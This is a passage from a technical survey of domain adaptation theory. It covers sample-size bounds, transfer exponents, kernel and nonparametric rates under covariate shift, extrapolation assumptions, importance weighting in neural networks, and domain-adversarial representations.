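The theorem requires far more source examples than necessary. Before its final simplification, the proof has the term (√d/r) · (1/(C·e·m·γ^d) + γ), in which C affects only the part for empty boxes, but the theorem divides both parts by C. Choosing γ to suit C·m instead of m gives a last term of 4√d / (r · (C·m)^(1/(d+1))), so m/C source examples are enough. With C = 1/2, that is twice as many instead of 2,048 times as many. This makes sense because m/C source examples put at least as many examples in each box, on average,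 as m target examples would. Urner's bound for fixed labels also requires only 1/C times as many examples.

The large sample requirement comes mostly from the dimension. In the square with a vertical boundary and C = 1/2, Urner's bound guarantees an error of at most 10% with probability 90% from about 470,000 source examples. The corresponding problem in ten dimensions requires about 1.5 × 10^23. These are upper bounds and may be very loose for such a simple boundary, but on some problems any method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. A grid with spacing 1/L has (L + 1)^d points, and every labelling of the grid with 0s and 1s satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so the hard example fits on the grid. With L = 10 and ε = δ = 1/8, the lower bound is about 134,000 samples in ten dimensions and 22 billion in twenty.

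### When only target data can decide

The nearest-neighbour result does not apply when the user needs a particular kind of predictor, such as one that is fast or easy to interpret. In that case, more source data cannot always replace target data, even if C is not too small. Learning theorists call this setting proper learning, where the algorithm must output a member of a fixed class.

Halfspace classifiers label everything on one side of a flat boundary 1 and everything on the other side 0. Let a and b be opposite points on a sphere with centre o. The labels are 1 at a, 0 at o and 1 at b. The source gives each point a probability of 1/3. There are two possible targets. Target 1 gives a and o a probability of 1/2 each, and target 2 gives b and o a probability of 1/2 each. The weight ratio is 2/3 for both targets, so no weight exceeds 3/2.

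Because o lies between a and b, no halfspace can label all three points correctly. The table shows the halfspaces that make only one mistake.

| Point labelled wrongly | Source error | Error on target 1 | Error on target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| o | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each target has a perfect halfspace, but the source data do not reveal which target is the real one. Every halfspace errs on at least one of the three points, and each point makes up half of at least one target. Whatever halfspace the learner picks, its error is therefore at least 1/2 on one of the targets. Without target data, the learner has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 on one of them, even with unlimited source data. (The original proof states that the errors on the two targets add up to 1. The first two rows of the table show that this is wrong, but the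 conclusion does not depend on it.)

A few unlabelled target inputs solve the problem, because a single a or b reveals the target. A sample of seven inputs contains at least one a or b with probability above 99%. The class of halfspaces is misspecified here, so the best halfspace depends on the target's input distribution.

Ben-David describes a general two-step remedy. The user first trains any accurate predictor, such as the nearest-neighbour rule, and uses it to label a large sample of target inputs. The user then trains a halfspace on these inputs and their predicted labels. In the example, a predictor that stores the three source labels would label the target inputs perfectly, and ERM would find the right halfspace.

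### Hardness on average

All these lower bounds concern the worst problem that the assumptions allow. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead studied the learner's average target error over problems drawn from a prior distribution that the learner knows. Each draw gives a source, a target and a labelling rule together.

With unlimited data, the learner knows both input distributions and the correct label wherever the source has nonzero probability. The best strategy is then to weight all the labelling rules that agree with the source labels by the prior, and give each target input its more probable label. Dong and colleagues measure the remaining doubt by the posterior target label uncertainty, the entropy of the label at a target input, averaged over the target distribution. With two labels, it is 0 bits if the source labels and the prior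 settle every target label, and 1 bit if both labels are equally likely everywhere.

If U is this uncertainty in bits and e* is the lowest attainable error given the data, every learner has an error of at least U²/4 + e*². This bound is never higher than e*, and computing U requires the same posterior probabilities as computing e*. U is therefore more useful for describing a problem than for proving stronger limits.

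One of the paper's examples places the source distribution on a quarter of a circle. The labelling rule is a straight line through the centre in a random direction, so opposite points on the circle get opposite labels.

- If the target is the opposite quarter, the source labels determine all the target labels. The uncertainty and the error are both zero.
- If the target is a neighbouring quarter, the boundary crosses the source half the time, and the learner can then locate it exactly. Otherwise it crosses the target at an unknown place. The best guess is the middle, which has an expected error of 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The average error over both cases is 12.5%.

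The source and target do not overlap in either case, so weights are useless. Points would have to move farther to turn one distribution into the other for the opposite quarter, although that is the easier problem.

In another example, the target inputs are always centred on the boundary between the labels. The learner can find the boundary from unlabelled inputs alone and needs only one labelled source example to tell which label belongs on which side. It succeeds on every problem in the family, not just on average over the prior, because it knows how the target distribution and the labelling rule are connected. A worst-case analysis could assume the same connection.

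Averaging does not always make a hard problem easier. The 2012 proof splits X at random, so with small samples the average error is also about 1/2. With unlimited data, the learner would find matches between source and target points, and the error would fall to zero. (Dong and colleagues' finite-sample formulas do not apply to this example, because they require the target distribution and the labelling rule to be independent given the sample.) In the earlier twelve-point example, source and target never share a point. If both versions of that example are equally likely, the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the error at 1/2, however much data the learner has.

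The two approaches differ most when hard problems are possible but rare. Suppose the prior puts 1% probability on problems where the learner can only guess, and the learner solves the rest perfectly. Its average error is 0.5%, but its worst-case error is 50%. The average is the relevant figure for someone who faces many problems drawn from that prior, but it is little assurance to someone with a single problem who does not know whether it is hard.

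Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often can't specify the prior precisely. Two users with different priors can disagree about how hard the same problem is, and if the source and target do not overlap, even unlimited source data and unlabelled target data may not settle who is right.

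## Smoothness, finer measures of overlap and extrapolation (from 2018)

The 2012 nearest-neighbour theorem relied on smooth labels but still required a fixed minimum ratio of source to target probability in every box. Later work lets that ratio shrink to zero as the regions get smaller.

Let f(x) be the average label at input x (for labels 0 and 1, the probability of label 1). In most of this section, smoothness means that f(x) and f(z) differ by at most L times the s-th power of the distance between x and z, with s between 0 and 1. With s = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition.

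### Comparing the probabilities of balls

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, compare how much probability the source and the target give to small balls. Their transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant c > 0 satisfies

source probability of the ball ≥ c · r^γ · target probability of the ball

for every ball centred on a target input, where r is the radius. (Hanneke and colleagues' exponent of the same name compares the errors of predictors instead.) If no weight exceeds W, then γ = 0 and c = 1/W. If part of the target support lies outside the source support, some balls have target probability but no source probability, so γ is infinite.

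Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the target is uniform, and the source has density |x|. The weight is 1/(2|x|), which grows without limit near 0. The source average of w² is infinite, so the bounds based on V do not apply. But a ball of radius r around 0 has source probability r² and target probability r, so the ratio of source to target probability is r. The ratio is at least r/2 for every other ball of radius r, so γ = 1.

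The source distribution gives probability 1 in 10,000 to the ball of radius 0.01 around 0, so in a source sample of 10,000, the example closest to 0 is typically about 0.01 away. If f is Lipschitz with L = 1, its value at that example differs from f(0) by at most about 0.01, even though the weight at 0 is infinite.

The exponent can also be finite when no density ratio exists. If the source fills a D-dimensional cube and the target lies on a d-dimensional surface inside it, the surface has source probability zero, but γ = D − d. For a flat slice through a cube, the H-delta-H distance for linear rules is at least 1/2, which makes the older bounds useless. If the source is the slice and the target is the cube, γ is infinite.

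### What a target label is worth

Kpotufe and Martinet's theorem covers classification with n_S labelled source examples and n_T labelled target examples. Suppose the inputs have d dimensions and the target is spread fairly evenly over its support. The best possible learner then has an excess target error, in the worst case and up to constants, of

(n_S^(q/(q + γ/s)) + n_T)^(−(b+1)/q), with q = 2 + d/s.

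The number b is larger if few target inputs have two almost equally likely labels. A majority vote among the nearest neighbours in the pooled sample attains this rate. The matching lower bound requires s·b to be at most d.

Inside the brackets, the source sample counts as n_S^(q/(q + γ/s)) target labels. The table gives this number for a million source examples in one dimension with s = 1, ignoring constants.

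| Transfer exponent γ | Source sample's worth in target labels | Source examples per target label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 31,600 | 32 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 250 |
| 5 | 180 | 5,600 |

With γ = 1, adding 500 target labels to a million source examples would help little, but adding 100,000 would help a lot. The number of source examples that a target label is worth also depends on the sample size. With 100 million source examples, it is about 100.

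The lower bound holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so unlabelled data and perfect importance weights cannot improve the rate. In the hard example from 2012, by contrast, knowing the weights made the problem trivial.

Users rarely know γ, so Kpotufe and Martinet also give an algorithm that selects which target labels to request. Roughly, it requests a target input's label only if too few of that input's nearest neighbours are labelled. Apart from logarithmic factors, it does as well as if it had requested every label. It probably requests none if the number of available target inputs is well below n_S^(d/(d+γ)), which is 1,000 for a million source examples and d = γ = 1, again ignoring constants.

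### Averaging over the target

The transfer exponent depends on the worst ball, even if few target inputs are near it. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, replaced the worst case with an average. For a radius h, their measure is

ρ_h = target average of 1/(source probability of the ball of radius h around x).

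It arises naturally from a simple predictor that averages the labels of all examples within distance h of x. The expected number of source examples in that ball is n_S times its source probability, and the noise in an average is inversely proportional to the number of labels averaged. With noise variance σ² and |f| at most M, the expected squared error on the target is at most a constant times

L²h^(2s) + (M² + σ²) · ρ_h / n_S.

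The first term is the cost of averaging over inputs where f differs, and the second covers noise and empty balls. In one dimension, suppose ρ_h grows no faster than h^(−a) as h shrinks, with a at least 1. Choosing h well then gives an error of order

(n_S^((2s+1)/(2s+a)) + n_T)^(−2s/(2s+1)),

and no method can do better on every pair of distributions with exponent a.

If the transfer exponent is γ, a is at most γ + 1, but it can be smaller. For example, if the target is uniform between 0 and 1 and the source has density 3x², the transfer exponent is 2, so a is at most 3. But ρ_h grows like 1/h², so a = 2 holds. For a Lipschitz f, using a = 2 instead of 3 improves the guaranteed error with source data alone from n_S^(−2/5) to n_S^(−1/2), which makes a million source examples worth about 31,600 target labels instead of 4,000. For the earlier source with density |x|, the rate is the same as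 without a shift, apart from a logarithmic factor (which Pathak and colleagues leave out of a similar example).

If no weight exceeds W, the effective number of labels is n_S/W + n_T, so one target label counts as much as W source examples at any sample size.

### Kernel regression with and without weights

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, measure smoothness through a kernel, as in the kernel ridge regression described earlier. They assume that the kernel's function space contains f. If no weight exceeds W, ordinary unweighted kernel ridge regression attains the best possible worst-case rate, up to a logarithmic factor. For a model with D parameters, its squared error on the target is of order

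σ² · W · D · log(n)/n.

For a common type of infinite-dimensional kernel, whose eigenvalues fall like 1/j², the error is of order (σ² · W · log(n)/n)^(2/3). In both cases the shift effectively divides the sample size by W.

As with the inequality R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h)/C, the reason is that the target average of any squared error is at most W times its source average. The user needs to know only the upper limit of the weights, which determines the complexity penalty. For the 1/j² kernel, the best penalty is proportional to W^(−1/3), so raising W from 1 to 8 halves it.

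This guarantee depends on using a penalty. Another standard method minimizes the squared error over all functions whose complexity is at most that of f. It does just as well as the penalized fit without a shift, but Ma and colleagues construct shifts for which its error is at least of order W³/n². If W grows like n^(2/3), this error stays above some positive constant, while the penalized fit's error shrinks like n^(−2/9). The penalized fit succeeds by choosing functions considerably more complex than f, which the other method excludes. However, W³/n² exceeds the penalized fit's rate only if W is above about n^(4/7). With a million examples, that means a largest weight above roughly 2,700, so the theorem is of little use for moderate shifts.

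If the weights are unbounded but V is finite, this argument no longer holds, so Ma and colleagues use the clipped weights mentioned earlier. With the cap at √(nV), they get nearly the same rates, with V in place of W. They do not prove that unweighted regression fails in this case.

Their cap is so high that it rarely changes a weight. In their example, the target is a standard normal distribution and the source has the same mean but variance 0.9, so V is only 1.006. With 10,000 examples the cap is about 100, and the weight exceeds it only at inputs more than nine standard deviations from the mean. In the two-group example with 1,000 people, the cap would be 53 and the largest weight is 5, so no weight would be clipped. This theorem does not justify the much lower caps that led to the wrong classifier in that example.

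Conditions on weights and conditions on balls cover different shifts. For the source with density |x|, V is infinite but γ is 1. For the two normal distributions, V is close to 1 but γ is infinite, because the ratio of target density to source density grows without limit in the tails.

### When both samples together beat the better one

In the rates with a plus sign, the larger term dominates, so using both samples improves on using the better one alone by at most a constant factor. Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, show that the gain can be much larger for some pairs of distributions. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, develops a general theory of when this happens.

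That theory uses the transfer function, the average of p_S(x)^(−g) over the target distribution, for g ≥ 0. It is large if many target inputs lie where the source is sparse. Let g_S be the value of g below which it is finite, and define g_T the same way, with p_T(x) in place of p_S(x). The third parameter is r = 2s/(2s + d), the usual rate exponent for an evenly spread target without a shift.

If g_S and g_T are both above r or both below it, the error is of the order of the smaller of

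n_S^(−min(g_S, r)) and n_T^(−min(g_T, r)),

which are the rates for each sample alone. If r lies between g_S and g_T, and n_T lies between n_S and n_S^(g_S/g_T), the rates multiply:

n_S^(−g_S(r − g_T)/(g_S − g_T)) · n_T^(−g_T(g_S − r)/(g_S − g_T)).

Outside that range of n_T, the better sample again determines the rate. These rates leave out logarithmic factors. Zamolodtchikov's matching lower bound assumes g_T is below 1 and uses Pareto distributions, which have heavy tails.

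Suppose the inputs follow exponential distributions with mean 1 in the source and mean 2 in the target, and f is Lipschitz. Then g_S = 1/2, g_T = 1 and r = 2/3, so the rates can multiply, giving (n_S · n_T)^(−1/3) when n_T is between √n_S and n_S. The table shows the squared error with a million source examples, ignoring constants.

| Target labels | Source alone | Target alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
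| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0022 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With 10,000 target labels, the error is less than half the error from either sample alone. One more target label then reduces the error as much as n_S/n_T = 100 more source examples would, but with 100,000 target labels, it reduces the error only as much as 10 more would. Fewer than 1,000 target labels do not improve the rate.

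The gain arises because each sample is more informative in a different region. The largest of a million source inputs is typically about 14, and 0.1% of target inputs are larger than that. These inputs account for much of the error when only source data is used. With 10,000 target examples, the target sample is denser than the source sample at inputs above about 10.6, where the source has few or no labels. The source sample is more informative at inputs below that.

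To exploit this, Zamolodtchikov's estimator sets the number of nearest neighbours separately at each input, based on an estimate of how dense each sample is there. Using it requires knowing r but not g_S or g_T.

The theory assumes that the probability of a ball of radius up to 1 is roughly its volume times the density at its centre. This excludes normal distributions, whose tails fall too quickly, and densities that vanish at a point, such as |x| and 3x². Zhou and Yang's rates apply to sources with such power-law densities when the target is uniform. With density 3x² and a Lipschitz f, source data alone give an error of order n_S^(−3/5). Pathak and colleagues' measure gives a slower rate, n_S^(−1/2), because that is the best rate for the hardest source–target pair with a = 2, and this pair is easier. When n_T is between n_S^(3/5) and n_S, the two samples together give an error of order n_S^(−1/2)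 · n_T^(−1/6). With a million source examples and 100,000 target labels, one more target label reduces the error about as much as three more source examples.

### Targets near a low-dimensional surface

One person's handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than the images in a large public collection. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, study targets of this kind. Their source fills a space of D dimensions, and their target lies within a distance t of a smooth d-dimensional surface (a manifold). They also allow s to exceed 1, which means that f has derivatives that are themselves smooth. The effective number of target labels is

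n_eff = n_S^((2s+d)/(2s+D)) + n_T.

The best possible squared error depends on how t compares with n_eff^(−1/(2s+d)):

- If t is much smaller, the error is of order n_eff^(−2s/(2s+d)), the same as if the target lay exactly on the surface.
- If t is much larger, the error is of order (n_S + n_T · t^(−(D−d)))^(−2s/(2s+D)), and one target label is worth t^(−(D−d)) source examples.

The threshold is the radius over which the best estimator pools examples. When t is below it, the target sample looks like a thin surface inside each ball of that radius. When t is above it, the sample fills the ball in all D dimensions, but more densely than if it were spread over the whole space.

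If D = 10, d = 2 and s = 1, a million source examples are worth only about 100 target labels, or 10,000 source examples per label. If the user also has 100 target labels, n_eff is 200 and the threshold is about 0.27, on a surface where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. At t = 0.5, a target label is worth 256 source examples, and at t = 1 it is worth one.

Source data are more useful when the function is smoother. With s = 4 and a target very close to the surface, a million source examples help about as much as 2,200 target labels. Wang and colleagues fit a low-degree polynomial around each target input, because methods that only average nearby labels cannot exploit smoothness beyond s = 1. Their estimator treats both samples alike, so it works without a record of which sample each example came from. For targets very close to the surface, they also give a version that estimates s and d from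 the data, but its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

### Beyond the source support

None of these rates guarantees that the error vanishes if the target extends beyond the source support. Kpotufe and Martinet add a term to their bound for this case, and some such term is unavoidable. For example, suppose f is Lipschitz with constant L and equals 0 on the source support. At a distance t outside that support, f could be as high as Lt or as low as −Lt. Both produce the same source data, so any prediction is wrong by at least Lt in at least one case.

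If f is a probability, the bound soon becomes useless away from the source. For example, if L = 1 and f is 1/2 at the edge of the source, f must lie between 0.45 and 0.55 at a distance of 0.05, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.5.

Stronger smoothness helps only near the edge of the source. If the second derivative of f is at most 1 in size, extending the tangent line from the edge gives an error of at most t²/2 at distance t. At a distance of 0.05 this bound is 0.00125, compared with 0.05 for a Lipschitz constant of 1. At a distance of 5 it is 12.5, compared with 5. Predicting far from the source requires an assumption about f that connects distant inputs. A correct parametric model provides one. For example, if f is a straight line, enough data on any interval determine it everywhere.

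### Additive functions

A less restrictive assumption is that f is a sum of functions of separate features, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + …, where each function can have any shape. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (2022), Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma show that such models can extrapolate to new combinations of feature values if the distribution of each feature on its own does not change much and the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, so that no feature is nearly determined by the others.

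For example, suppose a third of the source patients take neither of two drugs, a third take only drug A, and a third take only drug B. The three groups' average scores on a health measure are 10, 14 and 13, respectively. All target patients take both drugs, a combination that the source lacks. If the drugs' effects are additive, the average score in the target is 14 + 13 − 10 = 17. The error in this prediction is the sum of the errors in the averages for A and B, minus the error in the average for neither drug, so its square is at most nine times the mean squared error of the three averages.

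For two features, a short calculation gives a general bound. Let g = g_0 + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) be the difference between an additive predictor and the true f, where g_0 is a constant and g_1 and g_2 have mean zero under the source. Let W be the largest weight for either feature on its own, and let c be the largest absolute correlation under the source between any function of x_1 and any function of x_2.

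1. The source average of g² is at least (1 − c) times the sum of g_0² and the source averages of g_1² and g_2², because the two functions can cancel each other only as far as they are correlated.
2. The target averages of g_1² and g_2² are at most W times their source averages, because each involves only one feature.
3. The square of a sum of three numbers is at most three times the sum of their squares.

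The squared error on the target is therefore at most 3W/(1 − c) times the squared error on the source. For the two drugs, W is 3 and c is 1/2, which gives a factor of 18, twice the exact worst case. The bound does not depend on the weights for whole inputs, so it holds even when source and target have no inputs in common.

Each assumption matters, as changes to the example show:

- **The effects do not add up.** If the drugs interact and patients who take both score 25 on average, the source data are the same but the prediction of 17 is wrong by 8.
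- **A feature takes new values.** If the target patients take a double dose of drug A that no source patient takes, the source does not restrict f_1 at that dose.
- **The features always move together.** If half of the source patients take neither drug and the rest take both, the data reveal only the combined effect. If that is 7, drug A alone may account for all of it or none of it, so the average score for target patients who take only drug A could be 17 or 10.

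### Noise that reaches past the data

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, make an assumption about the noise instead. In the usual regression model, noise is added to the output, so y = f(x) + noise. In their pre-additive model, it is added to the input before a function g acts on it:

y = g(x + noise).

This model would be natural if a patient's response depended on the absorbed dose, which varies around the prescribed dose x. Some patients prescribed the highest dose absorb more than that, so their responses provide information about doses above the range of the data.

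Suppose the source inputs run from 1 to 2, g(u) = u², and the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. If g is increasing and the noise has median 0, the median of y at x is g(x). The 90th percentile of the noise is 0.4, so the 90th percentile of y at x is g(x + 0.4). The user knows neither g nor the noise distribution but can recover what is needed from the source:

1. At x = 1, the 90th percentile of y is 1.96. The median of y reaches 1.96 at x = 1.4, so the 90th percentile of the noise must be 0.4.
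2. At x = 2, the 90th percentile of y is 5.76. This must be g(2.4), so the median of y at x = 2.4 is 5.76, although the source has no inputs above 2.

Higher percentiles extend this up to 2.5, the furthest point the noise reaches. Engression can use this information because it models the whole conditional distribution of y. Shen and Meinshausen show that least squares and quantile regression cannot extrapolate under the same assumptions. More noise allows extrapolation over a greater distance but makes g harder to estimate from a finite sample.

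The assumptions can fail without any sign in the source data. If the inputs and noise stay the same but g(u) = u, the method predicts a median of 2.4 at x = 2.4.

- **The noise affects the output.** Suppose y = f(x) + noise, where f(x) = x up to 2 and f stays at 2 from there on. The source data are identical, but the median at 2.4 is 2.
- **The function is not increasing.** Suppose g(u) = u up to 2.5 but drops to 0 beyond it. Source inputs never reach the drop, even with noise. At x = 2.4, however, the noise carries 40% of cases past 2.5, and the median falls to 2.0.
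- **The target is too far away.** At x = 3, the median is g(3), and the source contains no information about g beyond 2.5. The function could keep rising at the same rate or almost level off, so the median could be 3 or barely above 2.5.

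## Neural networks and the shifts found in real data (from 2019)

A large neural network can usually fit every label in its training set, including wrong ones. This casts doubt on importance weighting, because weights determine which errors a model should avoid when it can't avoid them all, and a network that fits every label has no training errors to trade off.

### Weights that fade during training

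In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They used 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained the network from nine random starting points with each. After every epoch, or pass through the training data, they recorded the share of test images that the network labelled "dog".

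Early in training, the weights had a large effect on this share. After 1,000 epochs, most weightings gave about the same results as no weighting. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. Among networks trained with the same weighting but from different starting points, 78% agreed. The comparison is not quite fair, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks and so had less random variation.

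The effect of the weights also faded in BERT, a pretrained language model, when Byrd and Lipton trained it further to recognize sentences with the same meaning. But this took more than 100 epochs with the most extreme weights, and people usually train BERT on a new task for only three or four, so weights may still matter in ordinary use.

These experiments give every example in a class the same weight, so they test label shift. If each photograph clearly determines its label, a change in the proportion of cats is also covariate shift, because p(y|x) stays the same. The importance weight then takes only two values, one for each class. This equivalence no longer holds when labels are noisy, but weights had little effect even after Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. They did not test weights estimated from the inputs.

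### Why the limit ignores the weights

The usual losses for classification keep falling after the model has fitted every label. An example's margin z is the model's score for the correct answer, and it is positive when the model is right. For large z, the logistic loss is close to e^(−z), so making the scores larger always reduces it.

Suppose there are two training examples, one from group A at the point (1, 0) with label 1 and one from group B at (0, 1) with label 0. The model computes the score a·x₁ − b·x₂ and answers 1 if it is positive, so the two margins are a and b. Let the example from B have nine times the weight of the one from A, the same ratio as in the earlier two-group example. With the loss e^(−z), the total is

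e^(−a) + 9e^(−b).

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Starting from zero with very small steps, it gives a = log(1 + t) and b = log(1 + 9t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The boundary between the two answers depends only on the ratio b/a.

| Training time t | a | b | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.88 |
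| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 1.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 1.16 |

The weight adds at most log 9 ≈ 2.2 to b, while a and b both grow without limit, so their ratio approaches 1, its value without weights. An input at (3, 2) gets the answer 0 at t = 10 but 1 at t = 1,000.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for linear classifiers in general. If some linear rule fits all the training labels, gradient descent with any fixed positive weights approaches the maximum-margin rule, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that a weight of 3 is like including an example three times, and extra copies do not change which examples are nearest to the boundary.

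Convergence to this limit can be extremely slow. Xu and colleagues' bound on the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/log t, and in the example above b/a would not fall to 1.05 until t was about 10^19. Weights that favour examples close to the boundary can speed up convergence. If no linear rule fits all the labels, the weights do change the limit, which is the familiar case of a misspecified model.

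### Early stopping, penalties and a different loss

One remedy is to keep the scores from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on the squared size of the parameters restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, seemed to preserve some of the effect in one type of network, but they could not explain why.

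They objected that the strength of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the shift. Early stopping has the same problem. In the example, stopping at t = 10 or at t = 1,000 gives different boundaries, and the weights alone do not determine which is right. Importance-weighted validation, which works for any training method, is one way to choose between them.

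Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues instead changed the loss to one that falls like 1/z^k for large margins z, with k above zero, which is much slower than e^(−z). With k = 1 in the example, a³ grows like 3t and b³ like 27t, so b/a approaches the cube root of 9, about 2.08, as training continues.

The cube root means that ordinary importance weights have a weaker effect than intended. Wang and colleagues prove a result for two classes that form clusters in a space with many more dimensions than there are examples. The larger class has τ times as many training examples as the smaller one, but the classes are equally common in the target. With k = 1 and a weight of about τ³ on the smaller class, the target error is at most

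exp(−c · n‖μ‖⁴/(τd)),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of dimensions, ‖μ‖ the distance of each cluster's centre from the origin and c a constant. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin rule has an error of at least 1/8. For τ = 10, the prescribed weight is about 1,000, although the importance weight is only 10. The weighted training loss therefore no longer estimates target risk.

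They tested the loss on cats and dogs with a training ratio of 10 to 1, and on celebrity portraits where the largest of four groups had 1,446 training examples and the smallest had 33. Both test sets were balanced, so the experiments tested label shift and changes in group sizes but did not test covariate shift separately. When the networks fitted every training label, those trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the usual weighted loss. Early stopping improved accuracy with both losses. Discarding examples from the larger groups was also a strong baseline, and another modified loss did 2 points better on the cats and dogs after much tuning.

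### When reweighting gives the same predictor as ERM

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for squared error, where changing the tail of a classification loss does not help. They allow the weights to change during training, so the result also covers distributionally robust optimization (DRO). DRO minimizes the worst average loss over a set of distributions near the source, in practice by giving more weight to examples with high losses.

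In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, every gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the size of those multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable by such steps fits all the labels. For example, if the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with labels 2 and 3, and the parameters start at (0, 0, c), any reweighting method that drives the training error to zero ends at (2, 3, c). The third parameter never changes, although it may greatly affect predictions on target inputs.

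This also shows why zero training error is not the same as having a correct model. Shimodaira's result that a correct model needs no weights assumes that the source inputs vary enough to determine all the parameters. Here the source data contain no information about the third parameter, and no weighting can make up for that.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to fully connected neural networks. As the layers get wider, the difference between the predictions with and without weights shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. The theorem requires squared error, small steps, unlimited training, a particular initialization, and weights that converge to positive values. With a penalty on the parameters, the difference is of order √ε if the training error can still fall below ε. A penalty therefore has to worsen the fit noticeably before the weights change the predictions much.

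For classification, their result without a penalty covers only linear models. The version for wide networks requires a penalty and applies only to inputs far enough from the decision boundary.

The requirement that weights be positive matters because discarding an example gives it weight zero, which can change the limit. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing examples of one class changed the network's predictions, and that weighting failed to undo the change. Under covariate shift, a weight of exactly zero is correct for any source input that never occurs in the target, so a user who can identify such inputs has good reason to remove them.

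The paper's title is broader than its theorems, which describe the end of very long training. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that very wide networks may behave differently from ordinary ones, and that reweighting with early stopping has beaten ERM on some easy tasks. They add that reweighting, even with early stopping, has not brought significant gains on benchmarks of real applications. Since the limit of training depends on the training examples and the starting parameters, they recommend more varied data and pretraining on large datasets.

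### Features that make source and target look alike

Another approach changes the representation of the inputs instead of the weights. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016. It has three parts:

- An encoder turns each input into a list of features.
- A label classifier predicts the label from the features, using labelled source data.
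- A domain classifier tries to tell from the features whether an input came from the source or the target.

Training adjusts the encoder to help the label classifier and hinder the domain classifier. This is meant to reduce the source error and the distance between source and target, which are the first two terms of the H-delta-H bound.

DANN and related methods can work even without overlap. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, cite a test with plain handwritten digits as the source and digits laid over colour photographs as the target. Training on source data alone gives just over 55% accuracy on the target. Adding unlabelled target images raises this to more than 80%, while training with target labels gives more than 95%.

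The third term of the bound, the joint error, now also depends on the features, and training may increase it. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues show this with inputs on a line in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). The source is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The target is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A rule that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both, so the joint error is zero.

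If the encoder adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. But source inputs have label 1 in the upper half of that interval, and target inputs have it in the lower half. Any predictor that uses this feature is right on one distribution wherever it is wrong on the other, so its two error rates add up to 1.

A different encoder, which maps each target input x to 2 − x, would have made both the distributions and the labels match. Both encoders allow zero source error and zero distance, so the training objective cannot distinguish them. Covariate shift holds for the original inputs but not for the first encoder's features.

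Zhao and colleagues also state an upper bound that uses the true labelling rules in place of the joint error, as the alternative mentioned earlier does. As printed, the bound applies to any hypothesis class, but the twelve-point example contradicts this.

### Different proportions of labels

Matching the feature distributions of source and target is certain to cause errors if the labels have different proportions in the two. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where half of the source images and three quarters of the target images are cats. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier must answer "cat" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore calls only half of the target images cats and mislabels at least a quarter of all target images.

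The same counting argument shows that the source and target errors always add up to at least the difference in the proportion of cats. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers features that match only partly:

R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ · (D_labels − D_features)²,

provided that D_labels is at least D_features. Each D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. In the example with cats and dogs, exact matching gives a bound of only 2.4%, much weaker than the 25% from counting.

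In experiments with DANN on three digit datasets that differed in style and in the proportion of each digit, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, even as source accuracy kept improving. A user without target labels would not see the decline.

### Hidden gaps in overlap

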